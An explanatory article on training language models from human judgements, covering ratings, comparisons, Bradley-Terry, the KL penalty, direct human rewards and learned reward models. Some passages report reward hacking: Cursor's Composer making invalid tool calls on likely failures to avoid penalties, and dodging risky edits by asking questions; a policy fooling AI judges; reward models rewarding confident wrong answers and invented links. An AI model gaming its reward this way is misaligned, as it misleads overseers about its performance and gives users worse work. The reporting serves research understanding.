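# Training language models on human judgements directly or through a learned reward model

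## Human judgements as a training signal

A large language model gets most of its abilities from learning to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing. Training on human judgements comes later and has a narrower aim. People judge what the model writes, and developers use these judgements to train the model to write text that people consider good. Developers usually call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although some versions involve no reinforcement learning in the ordinary sense.

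Developers can use a human judgement to train a model in three ways. They can use it directly as the reward for the output that was judged. They can collect it with other judgements in a dataset and fit the model to that dataset by minimising a loss (a number that measures how badly the model matches the data). Or they can train a second model to predict people's judgements and use its predictions as the rewards. All three methods use much the same kind of data, but they differ greatly in how much they need and when they need it.

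### Prompts, responses and rewards

A prompt is the text a user gives the model, and a response is the text the model returns. The model writes a response one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities assigned to its tokens. The model is called a "policy" when it is viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. A policy can give different responses to the same prompt, and training changes how likely each response is.

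Developers usually train the model to imitate good answers written by people before they collect any judgements. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between demonstrations and comparisons with a student who needs to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. A demonstration is one courteous reply, with an apology and a new date. A comparison adds a worse reply, in which the student claims to have had no time and says that professors have to deal with it, so training can also steer the model away from replies like that. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives practical reasons for going beyond demonstrations: ideal answers are slow and expensive to write, qualities like tone have no single correct text, and people often find it much easier to choose between two drafts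 than to write a third.

Reinforcement learning uses judgements to train a model by trial and error. The model being trained, called the policy, writes a response and receives a numerical reward for it. An update then adjusts the model's parameters to make well-rewarded responses more probable. Suppose the policy writes four responses to one prompt, and two earn a reward of 1 while the others earn 0. A common form of the update compares each reward with the average of the other three, which makes the two successful responses more probable and the two failures less probable. The update needs only the reward, not a formula for how it was produced, so the reward can be a person's opinion. But a reward doesn't show what a better response would look like, so the update can't reinforce one unless the policy happens to write it.

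Tasks with automatic checks, such as code with unit tests or a sum with a known answer, do not need a person to judge each output or a model to predict those judgements. But as Liu and colleagues note, these checks capture only a narrow part of quality. The case for human judgement rests on qualities that only a judge can assess, such as whether an explanation is clear or a refusal is tactful.

### What a verdict contains

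The simplest judgement is a rating. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of feedback for text generation, gives an example in which a machine translates a Portuguese sentence praising Portuguese food as "The worst food in the world are Portuguese" and receives a score of 0.7. The score is useful for rejecting translations below some threshold, but it doesn't show that "best" has become "worst". Ratings also depend on how each person interprets the scale, since someone who sees one response in isolation has no fixed point to measure it against. If every good response gets full marks, ratings can't separate the good from the excellent, a problem that Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) call saturation in *The Benefits of Diversity*.

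A thumbs-up is a rating with one or two values, which users give in passing. It costs the developer almost nothing, but it is rare. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, found that users of Meta's assistant put a heart on about 0.1% of its messages. Their training data counted every message without a heart as a zero, so the zeros include good responses that readers didn't react to as well as bad ones. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chat models in live use, reports that people tend to skip the thumbs-up when the model asks a clarifying question and give it to the concrete answer that follows. They also tend to give it at the end of a conversation, where the last message is often a pleasantry. A model that learns to predict thumbs therefore favours long answers over useful questions. A thumbs-up seems to partly reflect the whole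 conversation, even though the data attach it to a single message.

With a comparison, a person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. This avoids much of the trouble caused by people using rating scales differently, and Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, judged comparisons generally easier to supply than ratings. But each comparison provides at most a single yes or no, without showing whether both responses were excellent or both dreadful, or why the person preferred one. In PRISM, a dataset of preferences from 1,500 people in 75 countries, someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, said that such positions change, and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer, presumably because it was right. But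 it was also longer and more cautious, and the recorded choice is equally compatible with a preference for length or caution. It would take many more comparisons, in which correctness, length and caution vary separately, to settle which of them people value.

Written corrections carry much more information. For the public dataset *HelpSteer3* (2025), more than 7,000 annotators took part in commenting on how helpful responses were and revising them in light of the comments. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single edit can serve as several other forms of judgement at once. The edited text is an example to imitate, the pair of texts is a comparison in which the edited version is preferred, and the amount of editing is a penalty that reinforcement learning can try to reduce. These uses rest on different assumptions. Imitation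 makes sense only if the edited text is good, whereas the comparison requires only that it be better than the original, which is a safer assumption when users fix the worst sentence and leave the rest. In tests with simulated users, methods that combined the signals did better than methods that used only one.

Edits can be a flawed training signal because people add information that the model had no way of knowing. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined clinicians' edits to AI-drafted notes from 30,000 medical encounters. They estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contain at least one change that nothing in the model's input supports, such as a test result that the clinician had seen elsewhere. The clinician was right to add the result, but a model trained to imitate the edited note learns to write down test results that are not in its input. When the researchers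 fine-tuned models on partly synthetic edits of hospital summaries, the raw edits increased unsupported content. Filtering out unsupported changes and matters of personal style kept much of the improvement and avoided most of the harm.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Comparisons arrive as choices, while reinforcement learning needs numbers. The standard bridge is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. It assumes that every response has a hidden score r, and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

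P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If A has a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.2, the difference is 1, sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, and the model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Zeng and colleagues trace the formula to the economics and psychology of choice. It can be derived by assuming that a person perceives each response's score with some random error and picks whichever looks higher. If the errors have one particular distribution, the result is exactly the sigmoid. On this interpretation, the 27% who choose B do so because they misperceive the scores, not because they have different tastes.

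Training uses the formula in reverse, to estimate scores from people's choices. If people chose A over B in 73 of 100 verdicts, the best estimate is that A's score is about 1 higher than B's. Real data rarely contain a hundred verdicts on the same pair, so developers fit a model that can score any response, choosing the parameters that make the full set of recorded choices most probable.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so comparisons can never fix the zero point. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 predict the same choices as 1.2 and 0.2, and a high score means that an item is better than the alternatives, not necessarily that it is good. Fageot and colleagues address this by treating a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item, whose score, the neutral point, they estimate along with the others. This puts ratings and comparisons on one scale. In their analysis, a mixture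 of the two could beat either alone for the same amount of human effort when the order of the best items mattered most and the algorithm chose which of those items to compare.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) identifies two weak points in the formula as a description of actual people. The first is that preferences can be circular. Someone may prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its brevity and C to A for its tone. No set of scores can reproduce this, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. The second is that people differ from each other. If half the annotators like short answers and the other half like long ones, the pooled verdicts split evenly and the fitted scores come out equal, just as they would if nobody cared about length. Pooled single comparisons can't recover the separate groups; for that, each person would have to rank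 at least three responses. Differences in annotators' reliability are a milder problem and easier to accommodate. Some researchers multiply the score difference by a number for each annotator's reliability, so that with a true difference of 1 a careful annotator (multiplier 2) picks the better response 88% of the time and a careless one (multiplier 0.5) 62%.

Despite this, the Bradley-Terry model has become the default. It is simple and tolerates noise. But it is an assumption about how people make judgements, and both reward-model methods and the best-known direct preference methods rely on it.

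### The KL penalty

A policy that does nothing except chase reward will go wherever the reward is highest, including places where the reward is mistaken. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training, the reference model, and charge the policy for moving away from it. The charge is proportional to the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities:

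KL(policy, reference) = sum over responses of policy(y) × log(policy(y) / reference(y))

Training then maximises the average reward minus β times this divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy matches the reference model, the divergence is zero. If the reference model splits its probability evenly between two responses and the policy gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.37.

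The exact solution shows how β affects the policy. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. If the two equally likely responses again differ in reward by 1, the better one gets 73% of the probability when β = 1, and all but about 1/22,000 of it when β = 0.1. A weak penalty therefore turns a modest difference in reward into near certainty, which is fine only if the reward is reliable. The policy can also only reweight responses that the reference model could already produce, so a response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, however large its reward.

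The main reason for the penalty, given by Liu and colleagues, is that the policy may otherwise drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses in an imperfect reward. The penalty limits how far the policy can drift but does not correct the reward. A penalty strict enough to prevent all exploitation would also prevent most learning.

### Fresh and stored outputs

Every judgement is about a particular output, and the source of that output matters. Fresh, or "on-policy", outputs are sampled from the policy as it stands during training. Stored outputs exist before training begins, often written by another model, and researchers call learning from them "offline".

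A judgement of a stored output stays valid, but it becomes less relevant as training proceeds. The policy starts to write things that were rare or absent in the collection, so the old judgements have less bearing on the mistakes it now makes. Judgements of fresh outputs apply to exactly what the policy currently does, but each update creates a need for new ones. With stored outputs, developers can gather judgements in advance, at whatever pace people work, and reuse them.

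### Three routes from verdict to policy

| Route | What the person supplies | What training changes | Can new outputs get a score without a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct human reward | A verdict on each output that is to earn a reward | The policy | No |
| Direct preference method | Verdicts on stored outputs, usually comparisons | The policy | Only roughly, through the policy's implicit reward |
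| Reward-model route | Verdicts on a sample of outputs, usually comparisons | A reward model, then the policy | Yes, from the reward model |

The last column explains much of the appeal of reward models. Han and colleagues trained a policy for roughly 10,000 steps with 128 examples in each, or more than a million examples in total, and a round of training took one or two days. A reward model can score examples as fast as the policy writes them, while a human judge would delay training. But the policy then learns from a prediction of what people would think. Training with a reward model also uses both kinds of output, because the model can learn from stored responses and then score fresh ones.

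The implicit reward in the middle row is a by-product of the direct preference method. A response scores highly if the policy gives it a higher probability than the reference model does, so the ratio of the two probabilities can serve as a rough score for new text. The basic version of the method does not use the ratio this way, because it trains only on stored comparisons and generates no new text.

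The word "direct" causes confusion because the literature applies it to both of the first two routes. *Bridging the Gap* discusses them under one heading, on using human feedback directly, and Kaufmann and colleagues write both of early systems that learned "directly from human rewards" and of "direct policy optimization" from stored preferences. Neither route uses a separate reward model, but they differ in most other respects. Direct human reward requires someone to judge outputs during training, or at least before each update. A direct preference method can run unattended on comparisons that people made months earlier about another model's responses, so it is further from live human judgement than the word "direct" suggests.

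## Using each human verdict as the reward

When a person's score for an output y serves directly as the reward, the training algorithm changes the policy's parameters by

step size × (score − baseline) × gradient of log policy(y)

The gradient is the direction of parameter change that raises that output's log-probability fastest, and calculating it requires only the policy. The person's score determines only how far to move along that direction and whether to move forwards or backwards. The baseline is a reference score, such as the average of recent scores, that separates outputs to encourage from outputs to discourage.

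### Noise, baselines and the number of verdicts

Suppose a policy gives two responses equal probability, and a person would score them 5 and 4. A single parameter controls the choice, and raising it favours the better response. The gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 for the better response and −0.5 for the worse one. Without a baseline, sampling the better response pushes the parameter up by 2.5, and sampling the worse one pushes it down by 2. The average push is 0.25 upwards, which is correct, but the individual pushes are eight or ten times as large and half of them go the wrong way. Subtracting a baseline of 4.5 from each score makes the push 0.25 upwards for either response.

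The baseline removed the noise here without changing the average update. Subtracting the same number from every score always leaves the average update unchanged, because the probabilities of all possible outputs must add up to one, so the effects of the subtraction cancel out across them.

With real outputs, much of the noise remains whatever baseline is used. Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, put the number of possible 20-token translations at about 10^94 for a vocabulary of 50,000, and the policy samples only one of them. The score also covers the whole output, so a good score reinforces clumsy phrases along with good ones. Another person might also have given the same output a different score.

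The usual remedy is to average over many outputs before each update. If each update uses 512 outputs and training takes 1,000 updates, people have to supply 512,000 verdicts. The basic method uses each verdict once, because the formula is only correct for outputs sampled from the current policy, and every update changes the policy.

### Agents trained by watching people

Researchers tried human rewards on robots and game characters well before they tried them on language models. A trainer watched the agent act and pressed a button to approve or disapprove. In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) trained a model to predict the trainer's feedback for each possible action, rather than using the feedback directly as a reward. The agent then took the action with the highest predicted feedback. On Tetris, agents cleared more than 50 lines a game on average by their third game, about ten times faster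 than the best agents that learned without a trainer.

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, gave two reasons for learning a model of the trainer. The agent can keep using the model after the trainer leaves, and the model can generalise to situations the trainer never judged. Reward models for language are attractive mainly for the same reasons, so Knox and Stone's method, TAMER, is closer to training with a reward model than to using human judgements directly as the reward.

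COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) uses human feedback directly in its update. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, based it on an experiment in which online workers trained a virtual dog to reach a goal without crossing forbidden squares. The dog was scripted to do badly, passably or well in its first two runs, depending on the group, and always to take the passable route in the third. Workers rated each step from −50 to 50. The average rating for the first step of the third run was +9.8 if the dog had done badly before, −18.3 if it had done passably and −10.8 if it had done well.

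The workers, then, were largely judging whether the dog had improved, in effect subtracting their own baseline. That is a problem for an algorithm that treats feedback as a fixed property of the action, but not for COACH, whose update depends on how much better an action is than the agent's current behaviour.

MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. One of the researchers trained it with a game controller, sending feedback of +1, +4 or −1. To allow for human reaction time, the algorithm credited each press to the action about 0.2 seconds earlier and, in decreasing amounts, to the actions before that. The robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. TAMER learned only the simpler ones and tended to forget them. In one test, the trainer rewarded TAMER many times in quick succession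 for staying still near a ball, and later only once. This weaker reward lowered the predicted feedback for staying still, and the robot drove off. In COACH, any reward for staying still makes the robot more likely to do so again.

The two-minute result is impressive, but it used an expert trainer and a policy that was a simple function of hand-built image features. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to learning from raw pixels in Minecraft. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), Shah, Halpern and colleagues found that COACH can settle on inferior behaviour under three plausible kinds of feedback, and proved that a modified version converges under all three.

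### Translation systems trained on ratings

Translation was a natural place to try the method on language because a bilingual reader can rate a translation much faster than write one. Nguyen and colleagues first trained translation models on about 190,000 sentence pairs from TED talks. The models then translated about 165,000 more sentences and received one rating for each. To reduce the noise, the researchers trained a second network to predict the final rating from the words written so far, which gave each word its own baseline.

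The raters were simulated, and each rating was a BLEU score, which measures how closely a translation's wording matches a reference translation on a scale that runs here from 0 to 100. One pass over the sentences raised the average score of the translations from 38.3 to 41.1 for German and from 32.8 to 33.9 for Chinese. But more than 95% of these sentences had also appeared in the earlier training. On new text, training on ratings raised the German score by 1.8 points, compared with 1.5 for a pass of training on reference translations. For Chinese, the gains were 0.9 points with ratings and 1.2 with reference translations. When the starting model was weak, training on reference translations raised scores on new text by more than twice as much as training on ratings.

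Nguyen and colleagues also made the ratings more like those of real people. Rounding them to six levels did no harm, and even ratings of only 0 or 1 produced a gain of at least one point. Consistently harsh or generous raters made little difference unless they were extremely harsh. Random disagreement did the most damage. In real evaluation data, one person could easily give anything from 20 to 80 to a translation with an average score of 50, and adding this much scatter removed about 30% of the improvement.

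That encouraging result assumes that the errors are random and average out around the right answer. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) tested real ratings in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, with less encouraging results. They used 148,000 star ratings that eBay users had given to Spanish translations of 69,412 English product titles. An earlier eBay system had written the translations, so they could train on stored verdicts without showing shoppers the output of unfinished models.

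The star ratings did not improve the model's translations. Its BLEU score was 28.38 before training and 28.19 after training with the stars as rewards. Shuffling the stars at random among the translations also gave 28.19. Training the model to imitate the logged translations raised the score to 34.47, but imitating only the five-star ones was no better than imitating a random selection of the same size. The gain came from training on product titles, which were new to the model.

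Checks by bilingual annotators help explain this. Their ratings of 1,000 titles did not correlate with the users' ratings. One title, for a packet of bean seeds in three colours, averaged 1.0 from users and 4.66 from annotators. Kreutzer and colleagues suspected that some users were rating the product, its picture or the whole transaction. Averaging more ratings of this kind would only measure the wrong thing more precisely. The annotators also agreed poorly with each other, so product titles may be hard to rate with stars.

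Search behaviour was more useful. A shopper typed a query in Spanish, eBay translated it into English to find products, and then translated the product titles back into Spanish. If the shopper clicked on a title, the researchers rewarded the words in its translation that matched the original query. For example, a shopper who searched for "candado" (a padlock) should see that word in the title rather than "cerradura", another word for a lock. Because the reward applies to individual words, it shows which part of the translation was right. It also comes from someone with a practical reason to care about the wording.

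The trained model reached a BLEU score of 34.52 and raised query recall, which measures how well titles match queries, from 45.96 to 68.12. Most of the improvement again came from the logged translations, since imitating them without the reward gave 34.39 and 63.21. The search signal added about five points of recall and hardly any BLEU. The researchers also had to combine the reward with imitation, because a model trained on the reward alone would have learned to write titles containing only the query.

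### Learning from comparisons without a reward model

The update formula can use a rating directly as a number, but a comparison only shows which result is better. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, Zhang, Wei and Ying (2024) showed how to find the best policy for a task with several steps from comparisons alone, without estimating how good any result is. Their algorithm starts with the last decision. In each possible situation, it tries two actions at a time and a person judges which results are better. This continues until there is enough evidence that one action beats each of the others more than half the time. The algorithm then goes back one step and compares the actions there in the same way, following each with the best actions already found for the later steps. It repeats this until it reaches the first step and the policy is complete.

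The person has to compare batches of results, because the better action can lose most single comparisons. Suppose action A gives a result worth 10 one time in ten and just under 1 otherwise, while action B always gives 1. A averages almost 1.9, but it loses nine comparisons out of ten. In an experiment built on this example, the algorithm settled on the wrong action with batches of two or four and found the right one with larger batches.

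Zhang and colleagues conclude that learning from human comparisons is "almost no harder than classic RL", in which the learner sees the true rewards. Their upper bound on the number of trials grows much like the classic one, apart from extra factors for the number of actions and steps. The proof assumes a finite list of situations, one policy that is best in all of them, and a judge who always picks the batch with the higher average reward.

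This setting is very different from training a language model. The bound grows with the number of situations and with the cube of the number of actions. If each token is an action, a vocabulary of 50,000 contributes a factor of about 10^14, and every different passage of text so far is a separate situation. Training may need fewer trials than the upper bound, but a bound this large doesn't show that training is practical. Classic reinforcement learning would also be impractical if it had to learn about each passage separately, so a method that is almost as easy could be impractical too.

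*Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang and Ying, 2024) presents an algorithm that doesn't use the list of situations. It makes a small random change to the policy's parameters and samples outputs from the old and new versions, which people then compare. It converts the new version's share of wins into a difference in score by inverting a formula such as Bradley-Terry. Then it moves the parameters in the direction of the random change if the new version won, or in the opposite direction if it lost.

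The weakness of this method is that it guesses which way to move the parameters and uses verdicts to test the guess, whereas the rating-based update calculates a direction for each output. Among billions of parameters, almost every random direction is nearly useless. The upper bound on the number of verdicts grows with the eighth power of the number of parameters, so doubling the parameters multiplies it by 256. The experiments used a five-by-five grid and a policy with about a hundred parameters. Each update took 1,000 pairs of outputs and 1,000 simulated judges for each pair, or a million verdicts.

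The final policy scored 1.94, against 1.80 for one trained with a reward model, each give or take about 0.09. It led direct preference optimisation, the best-known direct preference method, by far more, since that method scored −4.13. But 40% of moves on this grid went in the opposite direction to the one chosen, and the theory behind direct preference optimisation assumes this never happens. A language model always outputs the token it chooses, so the lead over direct preference optimisation is weak evidence of how the two methods would compare on text.

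*Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) removed the need to know how scores turn into choices. Its algorithm moves the policy towards whichever option wins the judges' vote, ignoring the margin. On one simulated robot, changing the formula behind the judges' choices cut the earlier algorithm's score from 1,734 to 1,346, but the newer one's only from 1,589 to 1,542. The newer algorithm used a single comparison per update in this test, though the policy was a tiny network and the judge was again a formula.

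### Accept and reject signals in live products

The practical successes have come from products in which people judge outputs as part of their normal work. The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Cursor trains the model behind Tab on which suggestions users accept and reject. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*.

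A simple version of the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25. The policy therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and other details.

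Cursor chose to train the policy to produce fewer bad suggestions, rather than train a separate model to predict acceptance and hide weak ones. Jackson and colleagues report that an outside researcher found such a filter in GitHub Copilot in 2022. Training the policy requires fresh outputs, so Cursor releases each new version to users, collects their reactions and trains again. Each cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

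The version released in September 2025 made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions barely changed. If users had accepted 25 out of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 25 out of 79. On these figures, the model mostly learned when not to make a suggestion. This is useful in a tool that interrupts people as they type, but it is not evidence that the model learned to write better code.

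In March 2026 Cursor described a similar system for Composer, an agent that carries out longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that each training cycle uses billions of tokens from user interactions, and that Cursor can produce a new version about every five hours. In live comparisons, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These gains are small for so much data. Jackson and colleagues say the signal is so noisy that training needs large batches even when all the outputs come from the current model.

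The policy can also exploit mistakes in how developers convert behaviour into a reward. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor corrected the reward in both cases.

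Direct human reward suits code completion because the verdicts arrive immediately and cost nothing extra, whereas buying as many from paid raters would be expensive. At 400 million requests a day, 512,000 requests come in within two minutes, although some produce no suggestion and therefore no verdict. The judgements are also better grounded than eBay's stars, because a programmer accepts or rejects one short piece of text seconds after it appears and has to deal with the consequences if it is wrong. These advantages are weaker for Composer's longer tasks, since an agent that works alone for hours gets fewer verdicts, though each one covers a finished piece of work.

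Chat provides far fewer verdicts. If users put a heart on 0.1% of messages, as they did with Meta's assistant, a batch of 512 messages contains about 0.5 hearts on average. Most batches contain none, so an update from one of them would have no approval to reinforce. Hearts are still informative in large numbers. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on them, and across ten versions of the assistant its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual changes in how often users gave hearts. However, users may also give hearts for flattery.

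## Training through a learned reward model

Most tasks have no supply of free verdicts like Cursor's, so developers need to get more use from a limited number. One way is to train a reward model on those verdicts and use it to score the rest of the policy's outputs.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the standard argument for using a learned reward model. They wanted to train agents that needed hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, and considered it "prohibitively expensive" to use human feedback directly as the reward throughout. To make training practical, they had to cut the feedback by several orders of magnitude.

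### Learning from short video clips

The system ran three processes at once. An agent practised a task, using reinforcement learning to increase its predicted reward. People watched pairs of clips of the agent and chose the one with better behaviour. A neural network, the reward model, learned from these choices and supplied the predicted rewards.

Each clip lasted one to two seconds, and people took three to five seconds on average to answer. The reward model scored every moment of a clip, and the Bradley-Terry formula converted the difference between the two clips' total scores into the probability that a person would prefer the higher-scoring clip. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which allows for careless answers even when one clip is obviously better. When the totals differ by 1, this assumption lowers the probability from 73% to 71%.

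The first tests used eight simulated robotics tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop forwards. These tasks have a known reward formula, which the researchers hid from the agents and used only to measure their performance. With 700 human comparisons per task, the agents did nearly as well as those trained on the formula itself. On one task they did better, apparently because people were told to favour a robot that stood upright, which helped the agents learn.

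Atari games were harder. Each agent learned from 5,500 human comparisons. The best results were better than those from training on the game's own score, but the Qbert agent failed to get past the first level. The method still saved a lot of human effort, since people judged less than 1% of the agents' behaviour across the experiments. Each Atari agent played for 50 million steps, about 925 hours at the speed of the clips, and people watched about five of those hours.

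The method also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a movement that is easy to recognise but hard to define mathematically. The training used 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

A reward model reduces the number of human judgements needed, but it still needs new ones as the agent changes. In a test with simulated judgements, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training. The reward model then captured only part of the goal. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't score any, so the same rally went on indefinitely.

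### From comparisons to a chat assistant

Developers train language models in much the same way. They collect comparisons, fit a reward model to them and train the policy to score well on that model. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) did this at Anthropic with models of up to 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers talked to an assistant, saw two responses at each turn and chose the more helpful one. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke harmful responses and chose the more harmful of the two. The first two rounds of data collection produced about 140,000 comparisons.

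The reward model also starts as a language model. Developers replace the layer that assigns a probability to each possible next token with one that converts the network's final internal state into a single number, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains. Scoring a response takes one pass through the network, whereas writing it takes one pass per token.

Training adjusts the reward model so that preferred responses score higher than rejected ones. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, give the standard loss, which for a single comparison is

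loss = −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula again. The loss is small when the reward model gives a high probability to the choice the person made. It is 0.31 if the preferred response scores 1 higher than the other, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 1.31 if the preferred response scores 1 lower. The strength of the correction also depends on the gap between the scores. It is 0.73 when the preferred response scores 1 lower, 0.27 when it scores 1 higher, and 0.007 when it scores 5 higher. Training therefore concentrates on comparisons that the reward model predicts wrongly or with little confidence.

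The standard loss doesn't account for how strongly a person prefers one response, although many datasets record this. Some developers have added fixed margins, so that the reward model is trained to score a "significantly better" response further above the alternative than a "slightly better" one. Afsharrad and colleagues object that this approach gives developers no way to determine how large the margins should be. Their method learns the boundaries between the grades from the data, along with the scores, and predicted preference strength to within one grade about 85% of the time. Bai and colleagues used a simpler method, dropping the weakest preferences and counting all the others equally.

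Anthropic's final reward model matched the crowdworkers' preferences in 74% of comparisons between responses from the earliest assistant. This fell to 67% for the latest assistants, because good responses are harder to tell apart. By comparison, Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. For helpfulness, the gap between two responses' scores also predicted well how often people would prefer the higher-scoring one.

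However, a reward model that predicts people's choices well also reproduces their mistakes. The crowdworkers did little fact-checking and often preferred responses with web links that didn't work, so an accurate model of their choices would reward invented links. The reward model also made mistakes of its own on text unlike its training responses, which were all written by models. In one test, Anthropic's researchers wrote two answers to a question about how American presidential elections work. One was an admission of not knowing, and the other was confident, detailed and subtly wrong. The reward model scored the wrong answer much higher.

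### Scoring responses that nobody has judged

Once the reward model is ready, the policy writes a response to each prompt and receives the reward model's score minus the KL penalty. Bai and colleagues set the penalty's strength, β, to only 0.001. The KL divergence was usually below 100, so the penalty was usually below 0.1, and a difference of 0.1 in score changes a predicted preference only from 50% to 52.5%. They suspected the penalty might be unnecessary. They also used proximal policy optimisation, which limits how far each update can move the policy.

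In this stage, a reward model can extend human verdicts to prompts that people never judged. Bai and colleagues took 137,000 prompts from conversations that crowdworkers had already judged and had a language model write 369,000 more, by showing it about ten good human prompts at a time and letting it continue the list. The policy wrote new responses to all of these prompts, and the reward model scored them. Nearly three quarters of the prompts had no human verdicts.

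If people had supplied the reward directly, one pass through these prompts would have required about 506,000 new judgements, more than three times the number of comparisons in the first two rounds, and a second run would have required as many again. A reward model can be reused for any number of runs. In one set of experiments, Bai and colleagues used a single reward model to train policies of seven different sizes.

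The extra scores are useful only while the reward model judges the new responses correctly. In the same experiments, training went well for roughly the first 150,000 responses. After that, the policy's scores from the reward model used in training rose faster than its scores from a second reward model trained on different comparisons, an early sign of overoptimisation.

Bai and colleagues therefore collected new comparisons on their latest policies and retrained the reward model about once a week. To test whether this helped, they trained two policies, each with about 44,000 comparisons. The comparisons for the first policy used only responses from the original assistant, while those for the second included responses from newer ones. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. They also preferred the best assistant's responses to those of professional writers about 57% of the time,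 although people who rarely check facts may be easily impressed by fluent text.

Some newer reward models write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained one to write marking criteria for chat questions, or its own solution to a maths or coding problem, and then choose between two responses. It received a reward of +1 if its choice matched the recorded preference and −1 if it didn't. It averaged 81.5 on three benchmarks, while the best model that only produced a score averaged 78.8 despite being more than twice as large. Writing out the reasoning takes a lot of computation, though. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used as many processors to run a reasoning judge as to train the policy. The policy earned its high scores by learning to fool AI judges.

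### One set of ratings, two routes

Bai and colleagues didn't train a policy directly on the crowdworkers' judgements, so their results can't show how much the reward model helped. An earlier translation experiment comes closer to showing this, because it used the same human ratings both directly as rewards and as training data for a reward model. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, ran it after eBay's star ratings failed, which they blamed on unreliable raters. This time the raters were university students who knew both German and English well.

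The students judged 800 English translations of German sentences from TED talks. Half came from a general translation system and half from a version adapted to TED talks. The researchers picked pairs of similar length but different quality. Sixteen students rated individual translations from 1 to 5, and fourteen compared the two translations in each pair. Some items appeared twice, which showed how consistent each student was.

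The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Agreement between students was low for both ratings (0.23) and comparisons (0.24). Ratings can be corrected for harsh or generous raters by measuring each one against that person's own average and spread, which raised agreement to 0.28. Keeping only the eight most self-consistent raters raised it to 0.51. For comparisons, keeping only the five most self-consistent students raised agreement to 0.39.

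Christiano and colleagues had found that people gave more consistent comparisons than scores, especially for robots. The translation students' results were more mixed. They found comparisons slightly easier and repeated their comparisons more reliably than their ratings (0.51 against 0.40), although a difference of this size could easily be chance with so few people. But they agreed with each other no better on comparisons than on ratings. They had particular trouble choosing between translations that were similar or similarly bad, and the researchers had no way to correct a comparison for one person's habits.

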